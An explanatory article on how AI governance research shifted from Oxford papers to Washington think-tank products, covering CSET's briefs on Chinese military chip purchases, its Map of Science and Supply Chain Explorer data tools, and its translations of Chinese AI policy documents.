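# How AI risk researchers' work changed when they moved to Washington: policy briefs, data products and Chinese translations

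## From Oxford research papers to a Washington research centre, 2018 to 2021

AI governance is the study of the rules, institutions and political choices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of the field grew out of a fear that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, such as a great-power war or machines that humans can no longer control. In the 2010s, many researchers who shared this fear worked at universities, notably at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One of their main funders was Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

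From 2019 a good deal of the money for AI risk research, and some of the researchers, went to Washington think tanks, which produce research meant to inform government decisions, usually outside academic journals. The most important one here is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The work shifted from long papers about the far future towards short briefs for agencies, datasets and translations of Chinese policy documents. People in the field still disagree about whether this made the research useful or shallow, and some think advocacy matters more than either kind of writing.

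### What the Oxford group wrote

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) is a good example of the earlier work. Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, a small group inside the Future of Humanity Institute. He finished a first draft in July 2017 and released version 1.0, which ran to 53 pages, on 27 August 2018. In the preface he warns that the text is "long and dense" and that newcomers may need several months to catch up. He wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who put extreme risks first, and he named the effective altruism community, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good. But a policymaker with a decision due within a week would have found little to use. Dafoe told readers not to expect strong advice even on which research to do first.

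Dafoe built the agenda around a scenario in which a leading AI company concludes that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research within 6 to 24 months. He defined the governance problem as preparing for that moment and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. His subject was transformative AI, which in this field usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He chose a looser threshold, "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", to avoid missing developments that look small at first.

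Dafoe's questions fall into three groups. Under "technical landscape", he asked what AI might become able to do, in what order and how suddenly. He discussed suddenness first, because if many abilities arrive at once, most research on their order is wasted. Under "AI politics", he asked how firms, states and publics would behave. He wanted to know whether a race between countries is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, whether a leader could keep its margin by closing off its research, and whether great powers would ever hand real authority to an international body. He sketched four such bodies, from weakest to strongest: one that sets safety standards, one that also checks compliance and authorises sanctions, one that can enforce the rules itself, and one that holds a monopoly on the dangerous technology. Under "ideal governance", he asked what humanity would build if it could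 cooperate well enough. He called this the least developed part of the agenda.

Even the most practical pages are this abstract. An appendix on forecasting says that for an important event E and an early indicator Y, P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) should both be close to 1, so that the indicator appears when the event is happening or close and is absent otherwise. This is sound advice for someone designing a forecasting study, but it leaves the reader to choose which event to forecast.

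### The founding of CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown $55 million over five years to start CSET. *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019) announced the grant on 28 February. It was the funder's largest grant to that point, according to *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris 2019). The reasoning was that well-advised officials would handle AI's risks better. Such a research centre was still an odd idea. Helen Toner, one of the founders, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that when the team described a whole organisation for emerging technology and national security, people asked whether that meant four people.

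CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. He recalled in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny* that he had made high-stakes decisions about new technologies in government with less data and analysis than he wanted. He meant CSET to supply the data and analysis he had lacked, and he put its offices next to the Capitol.

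Matheny's first projects differed sharply from the Oxford agenda. One measured countries' AI capabilities through investment, publications, data and hardware. Another dealt with skilled workers and protecting information from theft. The third, the closest to Dafoe's concerns, covered AI's effects on other strategic technologies, such as cyber operations, and on the risk of accidents and miscalculation between rival states. He also played down the power of AI systems at the time, but worried that they were brittle, since a student with undergraduate computer science training could fool most of them.

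As an example, Toner told Wiblin and Harris that officials kept asking about AI talent, so CSET staff looked up where students and researchers were, how they moved between countries and how immigration policy affected them. One fellow then worked out specific changes to the H-1B, a US visa for skilled workers, and to the green card process. Toner expected most of CSET's value to come from having time to lay out concrete options for decision-makers who had no time to think them through, rather than from brilliant new ideas. She said the Oxford centre looked at somewhat bigger and more global questions.

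### How a think tank differs from a university department

Brookings' *The Fifth Estate* (2016) sets out the political scientist Kent Weaver's classification of think tanks. "Universities without students" employ many academics and produce mainly book-length studies, contract researchers do commissioned work, and advocacy think tanks promote a position. The book also cites Christopher DeMuth's point that think tanks do research to change policy, whereas universities may do it for its own sake. CSET does not fit neatly into any of Weaver's categories. It is part of an actual university, and its long grant freed it from contract work, but it let officials' needs shape its topics.

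Smart Thinking's *How to transition from academia to think tanks* says that academic research needs no justification beyond adding to knowledge, while policy research has to serve a particular audience facing particular decisions. That audience affects the choice of question as well as the style. According to Elcano Royal Institute's *Think tanks and universities*, social and political agendas determine a think tank's programme, and academics often find little of interest in the same issues. Todd Moss, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, says in Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government* that his think tank's standard product had been a paper with regression tables. In government he never saw a regression table and instead received a steady stream of summaries, usually of a page or less.

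Officials' decisions set the deadlines for policy research. A journal article still counts if it comes out a year late, but *Career advice for policy researchers* counts policy research as a failure if it arrives after officials have decided, and adds that think tanks fail in this way very often. CSET planned most of its projects to last several months, alongside quick answers to individual agencies, while Dafoe's agenda took thirteen months to go from first draft to version 1.0.

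Think tanks also review work differently from journals, where an editor picks independent experts to assess a paper before publication and can reject it. A think tank generally arranges its own checks and decides for itself when a text is ready. In 2019, for example, CSET consulted two outside fellows who worked at leading AI companies, partly to catch silly mistakes about the technology.

Academics and think tank researchers also have different career incentives. Writing for think tanks can build a reputation among policy people, but Duck of Minerva's *Long-form Writing for Policy Audiences* warns academics that it "will not get you tenure". Think tank researchers often go on to government jobs. CSET aimed to train staff who could talk to both machine learning engineers and an undersecretary of defense, and then to see them take government posts.

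The products that come out of this system have names that recur in the field:

- A policy brief is a short document that states a problem, gives findings and recommends action to named decision-makers.
- A data brief is a short report whose main content is a quantitative finding from a dataset, with its method described.
- A congressional explainer is a plain account of a technology or policy choice, written or spoken for members of Congress and their staff.
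- A translation, in this setting, is an English version of a foreign policy document, most often a Chinese one.
- A data tool is a public website where users can explore a dataset themselves, such as CSET's map of the semiconductor supply chain.

CSET still published longer reports. In 2019 it planned to produce a full report from most projects, along with a shorter version, such as an op-ed.

### Growth to 2021, and the other organisations

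CSET grew fast, and by August 2021 it said it had more than 50 full-time staff, more than 120 reports and over $100 million in total funding for 2019 to 2025. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (Open Philanthropy, 2019) links to two later grants, of $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, which bring the funder's total to just under $102 million. By then, former staff had moved to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress.

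Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He went first to the White House and later became president of RAND. Dewey Murdick, the centre's first head of data science, was director when the August 2021 grant came through, so Open Philanthropy evidently thought the centre could do without its founder. Toner became interim executive director in September 2025, and CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still puts data skills and foreign languages near the top of its account of what makes the centre distinctive.

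Several other organisations are part of this history. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, publishes reports on defence and technology. RAND, a much older and larger research organisation, publishes technical and policy studies. An entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes most of RAND's work as programme evaluations that government agencies request and pay for. The Centre for the Governance of AI publishes research reports and academic papers. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which arrived later, helps technology experts move into government and policy jobs, and publishes career guides and interviews.

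### Why there was no clean break

Oxford scholars and Washington brief-writers did different work, but the difference was smaller than it may seem. The Oxford group had never written mainly for journals. Dafoe's *GovAI Annual Report 2018* describes ten pieces of work from a team of five full-time researchers. Two had appeared in academic journals and one was a chapter for an Oxford University Press book. The rest were reports, manuscripts, a reading list and a paper for the European Parliament. One of the reports, Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, included a new index for comparing countries' AI potential, which is close to what a data team in Washington would later produce. Ding was already sending out weekly translations of Chinese writing on AI, and he had been invited to lecture to Washington policy circles at Georgetown. Ding, Toner and Remco Zwetsloot had written together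 on America and China for *Foreign Affairs*, a magazine that officials read.

Dafoe's slide deck *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* listed "policy" as a fourth area of research beside the three in the agenda, and defined it as translating long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. His example was a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share profits above some enormous threshold, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. A congressional aide in 2019 could have done very little with this proposal. Before CSET existed, the Oxford researchers already wanted to reach policymakers, but they had not yet fitted much of their work to what an official could do that year.

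People in Washington were already working on AI and security before the Oxford researchers arrived. Dafoe's footnotes and reading lists from 2018 include a RAND paper on AI and nuclear war and a CNAS report on AI and international security. Open Philanthropy had already paid for outreach on *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig about the dangers of chasing technological superiority. Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote the RAND paper, is now a senior fellow at CSET.

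Most of the Washington centre's founders had made their careers in security or government, in work that did not depend on whether advanced AI was a catastrophic risk. The Open Philanthropy grant page lists seven members of the founding team besides Matheny, who had himself once worked at Oxford. Of the seven, only Toner has a biography that shows a link to people working on AI risk. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied China's AI industry from Beijing as an affiliate of Dafoe's centre. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology in its open-source branch. Murdick had worked at the Department of Homeland Security and IARPA, Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the military's highest appeals court. Short biographies cannot show what anyone privately worried about, and the wider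 staff did include people from the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy continued to fund Oxford while it backed the Washington centre. It awarded the Future of Humanity Institute £13.3 million in 2018, and Dafoe's centre was planning to expand. The people involved knew each other well. Dafoe thanked Toner, Zwetsloot, Danzig and Luke Muehlhauser, among others, for help with the 2018 agenda, and Muehlhauser handled the CSET grant a few months later.

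## How briefs, congressional explainers and data products are made

A short policy brief can rest on a lot of data work that its readers never see. In June 2022 Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu published CSET's *Silicon Twist*, a policy brief on how the Chinese military gets the chips it needs for AI. They started from about 66,000 purchase records. CSET also condensed the brief into a handout of roughly 600 words, known in Washington as a one-pager.

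### From 66,000 purchase records to 97 chips

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, publishes notices when it wants to buy something and when it has chosen a supplier. CSET collected the notices published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) used them to study military AI in general and explained how the collection works. *Silicon Twist* seems to draw on the same collection, though its total is about a hundred records higher.

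CSET sorted the notices by type. Requirements, inquiries and calls for bids show what a unit wants, while contract awards show which supplier won and so are better evidence of what the PLA has. CSET also recorded each notice's secrecy marking. Of the 66,207 notices, 49,913 were public, 14,024 confidential and 2,270 secret.

About 21,000 of the notices announced contracts for equipment, from toilet seats to combat drones. Of these, 18,354 were public and gave details such as the buyer and the winner. The PLA's service branches awarded only 3,726 of the public contracts. State-owned defence companies and their subsidiaries awarded most of the rest, so it is imprecise to call the buyers "the Chinese military".

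A typical record has a title, the name of the buying organisation, the type of purchase, some dates and a block of text. Researchers read the text and copied out the end user, supplier and price where they could find them. For the 2021 study, CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* lists 343 AI contracts, with a supplier for 331, an end user for 232 and a price for 205. CSET added machine translations for people who cannot read Chinese, but warned that they handle company and product names poorly. Outsiders can check how CSET read those 343 contracts, but they cannot easily rebuild the whole collection because CSET removed any text that would reveal where it had found the notices.

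Both studies found their contracts by keyword. For the 2021 study, Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the public contracts for 14 terms such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning". They got 523 hits and threw out 180 irrelevant ones by hand. "Learning", for instance, also brought up contracts for military education.

For *Silicon Twist* the search terms were words for processors and other chips. Ramish Zafar gives the numbers at each step in a trade press article, *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*:

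| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All notices | 66,321 |
| Contracts for equipment | 21,088 |
| Contracts that match a chip keyword | 323 |
| Contracts that explicitly mention an AI chip | 24 |
| Contracts that list a specific Intel, Nvidia or AMD product | 11 |

"AI chip" here covers graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel; field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which the buyer can rewire after manufacture; and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which do one kind of job. The researchers could identify 97 individual chips in the contracts, nearly all of them designed by Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel or Microsemi.

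The true number of chips is probably well above 97. The PLA awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts in the same months, whose purpose CSET could not see. The PLA also often buys finished AI systems from Chinese universities and private companies, which use American-designed chips themselves, and a keyword search for chips will miss many of these purchases. But an award does not prove delivery. The researchers thought the suppliers could fill the orders, but could not confirm that any chip arrived.

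### What the handout keeps and drops

The most useful finding in CSET's brief is that probably none of the chips had needed an export licence from the United States or any other government. Most were GPUs, which were not a controlled commodity. The American rule on military buyers did not cover chips made abroad and shipped from outside the United States, even if an American company had designed them. None of the seven Chinese suppliers was on the Commerce Department's lists of restricted companies. One of them, Sitonholy, was an official Nvidia partner. Commerce sanctioned it in 2024, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

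A single order through an unlisted supplier is enough to support this argument, because it shows a gap in the rules. But an official cannot learn from 24 contracts how much the gap adds to Chinese military power, or whether closing it is worth the cost to American chip companies.

According to the brief, a crackdown on the PLA's suppliers would be hard to carry out, because chips are difficult to track and there are many possible vendors. An embargo on all AI chips for China would cost American designers billions of dollars a year, since China uses about a quarter of the world's AI chips, and Taiwan and South Korea would be very reluctant to join. The brief favors controls based on a chip's technical characteristics, agreed with allies, and more government analysts who can read Chinese sources.

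In the brief's executive summary, CSET also reports that it found no public orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei's HiSilicon. It concedes that the question of whether and how to manage the PLA's access to chips involves "too many unknown variables to answer confidently."

The handout keeps the headline numbers, the names of the American designers, the finding about licences, and the objections to a crackdown and an embargo. It leaves out the keyword search, the absence of Chinese-designed chips, and the doubt about whether the United States should act at all. It still describes the evidence as a limited view.

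The handout's recommendations are more direct than those in the executive summary. They call for Congress to authorise, and the Commerce Department to design, a multilateral system of export controls based on the characteristics of the technology. They also call for Commerce to publish the list of emerging and foundational technologies that a 2018 law requires, and to put high-end chips on it. The handout ends with Fedasiuk's email address so that aides can write to him with questions.

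The handout contains one serious overstatement. It says the cases "prove" that the Chinese military uses intermediaries to get American-designed chips, and it describes the 97 chips as "sold" to the military. The executive summary describes the military as "placing orders", which is all the records show. Someone who read only the handout would reasonably think the chips had arrived.

Fedasiuk was more careful in an interview with the news site FedScoop. He expected the proposed controls to have a substantial effect if governments applied them widely, but said this was hard to quantify. The Commerce Department introduced controls based on chip performance in October 2022, but that alone doesn't show that the brief had any influence.

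CSET still publishes short summaries of this kind, including one that accompanies *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, its 2025 study of the PLA's AI suppliers.

### The parts of a brief for agencies

The handout recommended actions for Congress and the Commerce Department but gave no dates or costs. *Red Lines* (Remler, June 2026), a more recent report from the Center for a New American Security, assesses the risks to American security from advanced Chinese AI systems. At 19 pages before the endnotes, it is long for a brief, but its one-page executive summary includes all six recommendations.

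Remler starts with the threat from capable Chinese AI systems that anyone can download, which at least seven developers now make. He sorts the risks into three areas: military and cyber uses, censorship and influence, and economic dependence. He mainly argues that officials should look at what Chinese systems can do and worry less about how far they trail American ones. A system that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American system is better at it.

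He also identifies what the government is failing to do. The Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model came out. Such criticism is important in a brief for an agency because it connects a general danger to something particular officials do badly or not at all.

Each recommendation then names the agency responsible:

| Lead agency | What it should do | Timetable | Money or authority |
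|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Publish risk assessments of new Chinese AI systems | Within 72 hours of release | $10–20 million a year from Congress; an existing law, plus an order from the secretary |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Issue security alerts and set up a centre where AI companies share information about threats | None given | $10–15 million to start, from its own budget, Congress and membership fees |
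| Commerce | Write security testing guidelines for US companies that host models from foreign adversaries | None given | None given |
| Energy | Test Chinese systems in secret at the national laboratories | None given | Computing from the Genesis Mission, an existing programme |
| State | Convene a core group of allies | Monthly meetings; three workstreams within four months | None given |
| Commerce | Report on China's AI industry | Twice a year | A House bill would already require yearly reports |

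The first recommendation is the most complete. Remler names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that would run the assessments, and lists the departments that should help it design the tests. He specifies the minimum tests, such as whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent, and sets a 96-hour limit for sharing classified results inside the government. A new model family or a major upgrade would trigger an assessment.

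This much detail shows an official which agency is responsible for the proposal, and lets anyone check a year later whether the agency did it. But the proposal could still be wrong. Remler gives no breakdown of the $10–20 million, and three days is very little time to test a new AI system. He argues that a preliminary assessment is better than none when American companies are already adopting the model. That is reasonable if officials treat early results as provisional, but a published government verdict may be hard to retract.

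Unlike most recommendations in this kind of writing, the proposal for allied meetings includes a condition for abandoning it. Remler thinks such a group could easily meet often and achieve little, and says governments should dissolve it if it has no measurable results within a year.

As with *Silicon Twist*, the summary does not quite match the full text. The testing guidelines are for cloud providers in the summary, but in the body they cover any US-based company that hosts or distributes the models, or sells managed access to them, which is a much larger group. A staff member drafting a rule from the summary alone would get its scope wrong.

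The front matter also helps readers judge the report. Remler led AI policy in a State Department technology office before he joined the think tank. He thanks six people, including colleagues, for comments on drafts, and dozens of experts who gave interviews or came to a roundtable. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the work. The think tank says it takes no institutional positions and does not lobby.

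### Explainers, briefings and testimony for Congress

Agencies write and enforce rules, while members of Congress and their staff mostly have to decide what to think of a bill, often by a fixed date. On 22 April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to discuss a package of bills on China's access to American AI chips and chipmaking equipment. CSET published an explainer two days earlier on the blog of its Emerging Technology Observatory, which also hosts CSET's public data tools.

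McFaul and Bresnick open *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* with the date of the session and the bills. They then focus on one question, whether access to advanced American computing power would help the PLA build and use military AI. They answer yes within the first few paragraphs and give three takeaways before any evidence. They close by repeating the takeaways in slightly longer form, which suits an aide who reads only the beginning and end.

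McFaul and Bresnick describe two routes by which American chips help the PLA. In the indirect route, Chinese companies train AI models on American-designed chips, and military units then request those models. In March 2025, for example, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training system that would work with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" functions. The other route is to request the chips themselves. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. A July 2024 request was for supercomputer time on Nvidia V100 or A100 chips, which would have let the unit use them without owning any hardware.

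The documents are requests for proposals, which are weaker evidence than the contract awards behind *Silicon Twist*. They show what units wanted, and many may never have led to a contract. McFaul and Bresnick admit that they cannot tell how widely the PLA uses American chips, and that many of the documents require Chinese technology. They had not yet published much of the research they drew on, so a staff member could not have checked it before the session.

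They decline to judge any particular bill, and at the start they set aside the economic trade-offs and China's efforts to make its own chips. Yet in the last sentence they write that restrictions may have costs for industry but that inaction "risks far graver consequences" for national security. The evidence in the post supports their answer to the narrow question but not this comparison, because they never estimate the costs. A member of Congress worried about those costs would have learned very little about them.

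Witnesses at a hearing can advocate a policy more openly. They are invited by a committee and normally submit a written statement, give a short version aloud and answer questions. McGuire (2025) wrote a statement on chip controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee that November. One of its numbered points is that country-wide restrictions on advanced chipmaking equipment are "necessary to close all loopholes." A staff member could turn a point like that into a clause of a bill or a question for the next witness.

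CSET's own staff testify too. In May 2025 Helen Toner told a House Judiciary subcommittee about trade secrets and AI, and in July William Hannas spoke to the Senate's small business committee about how China acquires foreign technology. CSET also answers formal requests for comment from the executive branch and briefs congressional staff in private. Outsiders can read CSET's reports and what Toner submitted to the subcommittee, but they usually can't find out what an analyst told an aide in private, or how confidently.

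### How the Map of Science groups papers

The Map of Science, which CSET launched in October 2021, is meant to help policymakers find trends in research around the world. Like CSET's other data tools, it is not built around a single argument. Users can look for areas that are growing quickly, for instance, or those in which one country publishes a lot.

The unit of the map is the research cluster, a group of related papers. Until recently the clusters depended only on citations, and CSET's *Map of Science* (2023) had more than 85,000 of them. This sometimes put papers on wildly different subjects together because one happened to cite another, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains. In December 2025 the team switched to a method that also compares the wording of titles and abstracts. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the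 clusters describes the steps:

1. The team combines several databases into a collection of more than 280 million publications.
2. A language model that works across many languages turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers. Papers with similar wording get similar numbers, and the team links them in a network.
3. The team merges this network with a second one, in which a link means that one paper cites another.
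4. An algorithm called Leiden looks for the best way to divide the merged network into clusters.
5. Because the algorithm involves chance, two runs can put the same paper in different clusters. The team therefore sets aside papers with too few connections, removes links that make the results unstable and runs the algorithm again.
6. The team breaks up any cluster with fewer than 50 papers and moves its papers to the cluster where they have the strongest links. The papers from step 5 then join clusters in the same way.

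In step 4, "best" means the highest modularity, a standard measure of how well a division separates a network into groups. For a simple network, the formula is

Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ],

summed over all the clusters. Here m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number inside one cluster, and d is the total number of links that each paper in that cluster has, added up. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the cluster. The second is the share to expect if the links were random. Suppose there are 10 links in total and two clusters, with 4 links inside each cluster and 2 between them. Then d is 10 for each cluster, and Q = 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.3. A division no better than chance would score about 0.

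The map groups published papers into about 91,000 clusters, linked by citations and shared vocabulary. Most clusters contain hundreds of papers. The map leaves out work that companies and military laboratories don't publish, and its data for the most recent years are incomplete.

A more awkward problem is that the map can hide new fields. In step 5, a paper can help define the clusters only if it is more than 1,000 days old and has enough citations. The team last redrew the clusters in December 2025. If it counted back from that date, no paper published after about March 2023 helped set the boundaries. Newer papers appear on the map, but only inside clusters that older papers defined. A field that began in 2024 would show up as growth in one or more existing clusters, and a user might not recognise it as new. This is a real weakness in a tool meant to help officials spot emerging technology,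 although the clusters would be less stable without the age limit.

Users also cannot track a cluster over time. The team rebuilds the map from scratch with each update, and the new clusters do not correspond to the old ones. An analyst who cited a cluster in a 2024 brief may not be able to find it today.

### How the Supply Chain Explorer measures market share

CSET's other well-known tool, the Supply Chain Explorer, shows non-specialists how advanced computer chips are produced. CSET first released it in October 2022. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the Explorer, CSET divides production into stages, such as fabrication. Each stage consists of processes, such as photolithography, which uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. Each process needs inputs, which may be machines or materials. Users can click on an input to see which countries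 and companies supply it.

Most of the market shares come from TechInsights, a research firm that asks companies about their revenue and fills gaps with public information and modelling. CSET assigns each company to the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered and adds up each country's shares. It also shades inputs by how concentrated the supply is. An input gets the darkest shade if companies from one country have more than 75% of the market, and a medium shade if it takes two or three countries to reach 75%. By these rules, lithography tools should get the darkest shade, since Dutch companies had 79% of the market in 2024. Deposition tools, which coat wafers with thin layers of material, should get the medium shade, since American companies had 61% and Japanese companies had 15%.

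The headquarters rule can produce odd results. In an analysis of the same data, CSET found that China and Japan tied for first place in dry stripping tools, which remove leftover material from wafers, with 35% of the market each. The largest supplier is Mattson Technology, a US-based company that a Chinese firm bought in 2016. NAURA, a Chinese toolmaker, had only 7% of the market. China's 35% is therefore correct as a measure of ownership, but it would mislead an official who wanted to know how many of these machines are made in China.

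Percentages also don't show the size of the market. Dry stripping tools were worth about $300 million in 2024, while dry etch tools, which carve patterns into wafers, were worth about $18.5 billion. China's 35% share of the smaller market was therefore worth roughly $105 million, while its 11% share of the larger one was worth about $2 billion, nearly twenty times as much. The Explorer does not show market sizes, so someone who sorted inputs by China's share would get their commercial importance in the wrong order.

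The data leave out machines that a conglomerate makes only for its own use, and do not record where each sale took place. CSET also warns that market share lags behind innovation, and cautions against using it to judge what a particular company can build. For example, a Chinese toolmaker with a working prototype of an advanced machine could still have a market share of zero.

CSET turned the July 2025 update of the Explorer into several other products. It published the analysis of China's gains, including a rise in its share of deposition tools from 2% to 7% in five years. On 16 July it held an event, *Rewiring the Chip Landscape*, where industry experts and former officials discussed what the figures meant for national security. A year later CSET repeated the analysis with data for 2025. Chinese companies had continued to gain in fabrication tools, but had lost some ground in every main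 category of tools for assembly, testing and packaging.

### What Project ATLAS adds

CSET's newest data project relies much more on language models, the kind of AI that writes and summarises text. *Project Atlas* describes plans to use them to extract information from research papers, describe areas of science in plain language and predict which areas will grow. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, pays for the project.

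The first visible result came in April 2026, when every cluster on the Map of Science got a title and a summary. Users now see both when they hover over a cluster, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *New update to the Map of Science*. Previously, they had to work out a cluster's subject from lists of keywords and papers.

A Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, writes each cluster's title and summary. It is given the cluster's main fields, some keywords and the titles of ten central papers, but not their abstracts or full text. A second prompt then rewords the summary to keep it neutral and short. The Observatory counts this as a safeguard against invented claims, and its staff check some clusters by hand, but it warns that errors may remain. The summaries are probably good enough to tell a user whether a cluster is about batteries or vaccines, but they are a weak basis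 for saying in a brief what researchers have found.

ATLAS will also add a Map of Patents. In July 2026 the Observatory still listed the map as forthcoming, but it had already published the underlying data. The method is similar to the one for papers. The team first combines filings for the same invention in different countries into a "family", so that each invention counts once. It then links families by citations, wording and patent offices' official categories. It runs the clustering algorithm five times and keeps a link only if the two families land in the same cluster at least twice, which gives about 116,000 clusters.

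CSET wants to connect the patents to the research papers. Its September 2026 report, *Creating ATLAS*, summarises experts' advice on how to do this. Linking the two could help officials see which areas of science are turning into inventions. The linked data would still miss inventions that companies keep as trade secrets, and a patent shows only that someone wanted legal protection for an idea, not that anyone uses it.

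## Translated Chinese documents: selection, accuracy and use

Many Chinese AI experts can read American research papers and government reports in English, but few American officials can read Chinese. A draft standard or a leader's speech can be on a public website in Beijing for years before anyone in Congress learns what is in it. An English version is therefore useful in Washington even without an argument or recommendation, and other researchers can use it in their own work. The translator also has a good deal of influence, because most people who rely on the English cannot check it.

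### From a student newsletter to a translation team

Jeffrey Ding published his weekly translations in a newsletter called ChinAI. In 2018 he was a graduate student at Oxford and the China lead in Dafoe's group. Most of an early issue, *The Bostrom of China?*, covers an essay on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The essay is by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who considers superintelligence a threat to human existence. Zhao wants energy to be so plentiful that people and machines need not compete for it, and he wants any system to destroy itself if it tries to modify its own programming. He also thinks humanity would need a new kind of world politics, which he calls "all-under-heaven".

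The essay was relevant to work at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made superintelligence a subject of research. A friend sent it to Ding, who had never heard of Zhao. He asked a professor of political philosophy, who told him that Zhao was very influential in China. Ding put the full translation in an online document and thanked the readers who commented on his translations. He hoped to dispel the idea that nobody in China discussed AI ethics. One essay is enough to refute that idea, but readers can't tell from it how many Chinese officials shared Zhao's worries.

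CSET made translation a regular part of its work, much of it on official documents. Its translation manager, Ben Murphy, worked at the CIA for 14 years in jobs including linguist, analyst and editor, according to CSET's *Ben Murphy*. CSET calls the team in-house, but it has also used outside translators. Etcetera Language Group did CSET's translation of the *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2020), which outlines China's 14th Five-Year Plan, and Murphy edited it. CSET finished the translation four weeks after Xinhua, the state news agency, released the Chinese text.

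CSET begins that translation with the original title, the names of the translator and editor, the date and a link to an archived copy of the Chinese text. Anyone who reads Chinese can use the archived copy to check the English, even if Beijing later changes or removes the original page.

CSET's researchers use Chinese texts as sources. *Chokepoints* (2022) is based on a 2018 series of articles in a Chinese state newspaper about 35 technologies that China depended on importing. CSET made the articles available in English for the first time. Its studies of military contracts also required staff who could read the purchase records in Chinese.

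Anyone can ask CSET for a document through a request form. CSET also publishes "translation snapshots", short posts that describe a group of related translations. In one of these, CSET (2025) covers five Chinese documents on standards for AI, most of them about the safety and security of generative AI:

| Chinese document | Published in Chinese | Translated by CSET | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirements for generative AI services (technical document) | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 5 weeks |
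| Basic requirements for generative AI services (draft national standard) | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | over 6 months |
| Guidelines for setting AI standards | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 15 months |
| Draft standard on data labelling | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 | almost 19 months |
| Draft standard on training data | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | 19 months |

The Chinese word *anquan* in several of these titles can mean either safety or security, so a translator has to pick one or write both. CSET concludes that China's AI safety standards mainly reflect the leadership's fear of content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including wrong answers about Chinese politics and history. An American who hears that China has such standards might instead think of the dangers that Dafoe wrote about. The technical document lists more than 30 risks, and some of them, such as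 algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, worry regulators in many countries. CSET doubts that companies in a hurry to release new models will follow the standards closely.

The training data standard shows how hard it is to keep translations current. China finalised the standard in April 2025, seven months before CSET published a translation of the draft. CSET could find no public copy of the final text, so the draft was the best version it could offer. CSET reports that China's standards body now often withholds new generative AI safety standards for months. It mentions the final version next to the entry because an official who quoted the draft as the rule in force might be wrong.

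### How archives choose documents

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, runs a similar archive called Interpret: China, which began in February 2022 with money from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. CSET's snapshot describes its choices only as the "most noteworthy" translations on the subject, whereas CSIS publishes its criteria. Its staff consider who wrote and published a document, how widely others cite it, and whether it shows the range of debate on a topic. They also consider whether it gives the official line or a new argument that might affect policy, and whether the author meant to send a signal to people in China or abroad.

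These criteria are sensible, but they admit documents of very different authority. They include Party directives for their official status and professors' provocative articles for their unofficial views. A congressional aide who finds both in the same archive needs to know whether a document is official before quoting it as evidence of China's position.

*The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* examines 335 texts from Interpret alongside their Chinese originals and attributes the archive's slant more to selection and framing than to mistranslation. The archive mostly presents China through security competition and economic development, with bursts of material about Taiwan and military tension. Many of the Chinese texts have a tone of grievance and urgency, which a faithful translation preserves. This emphasis is weak evidence of bias, since an archive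 for policymakers would have more on Taiwan than on rural education. But someone who read only these texts could easily conclude that Chinese writers think about little except rivalry.

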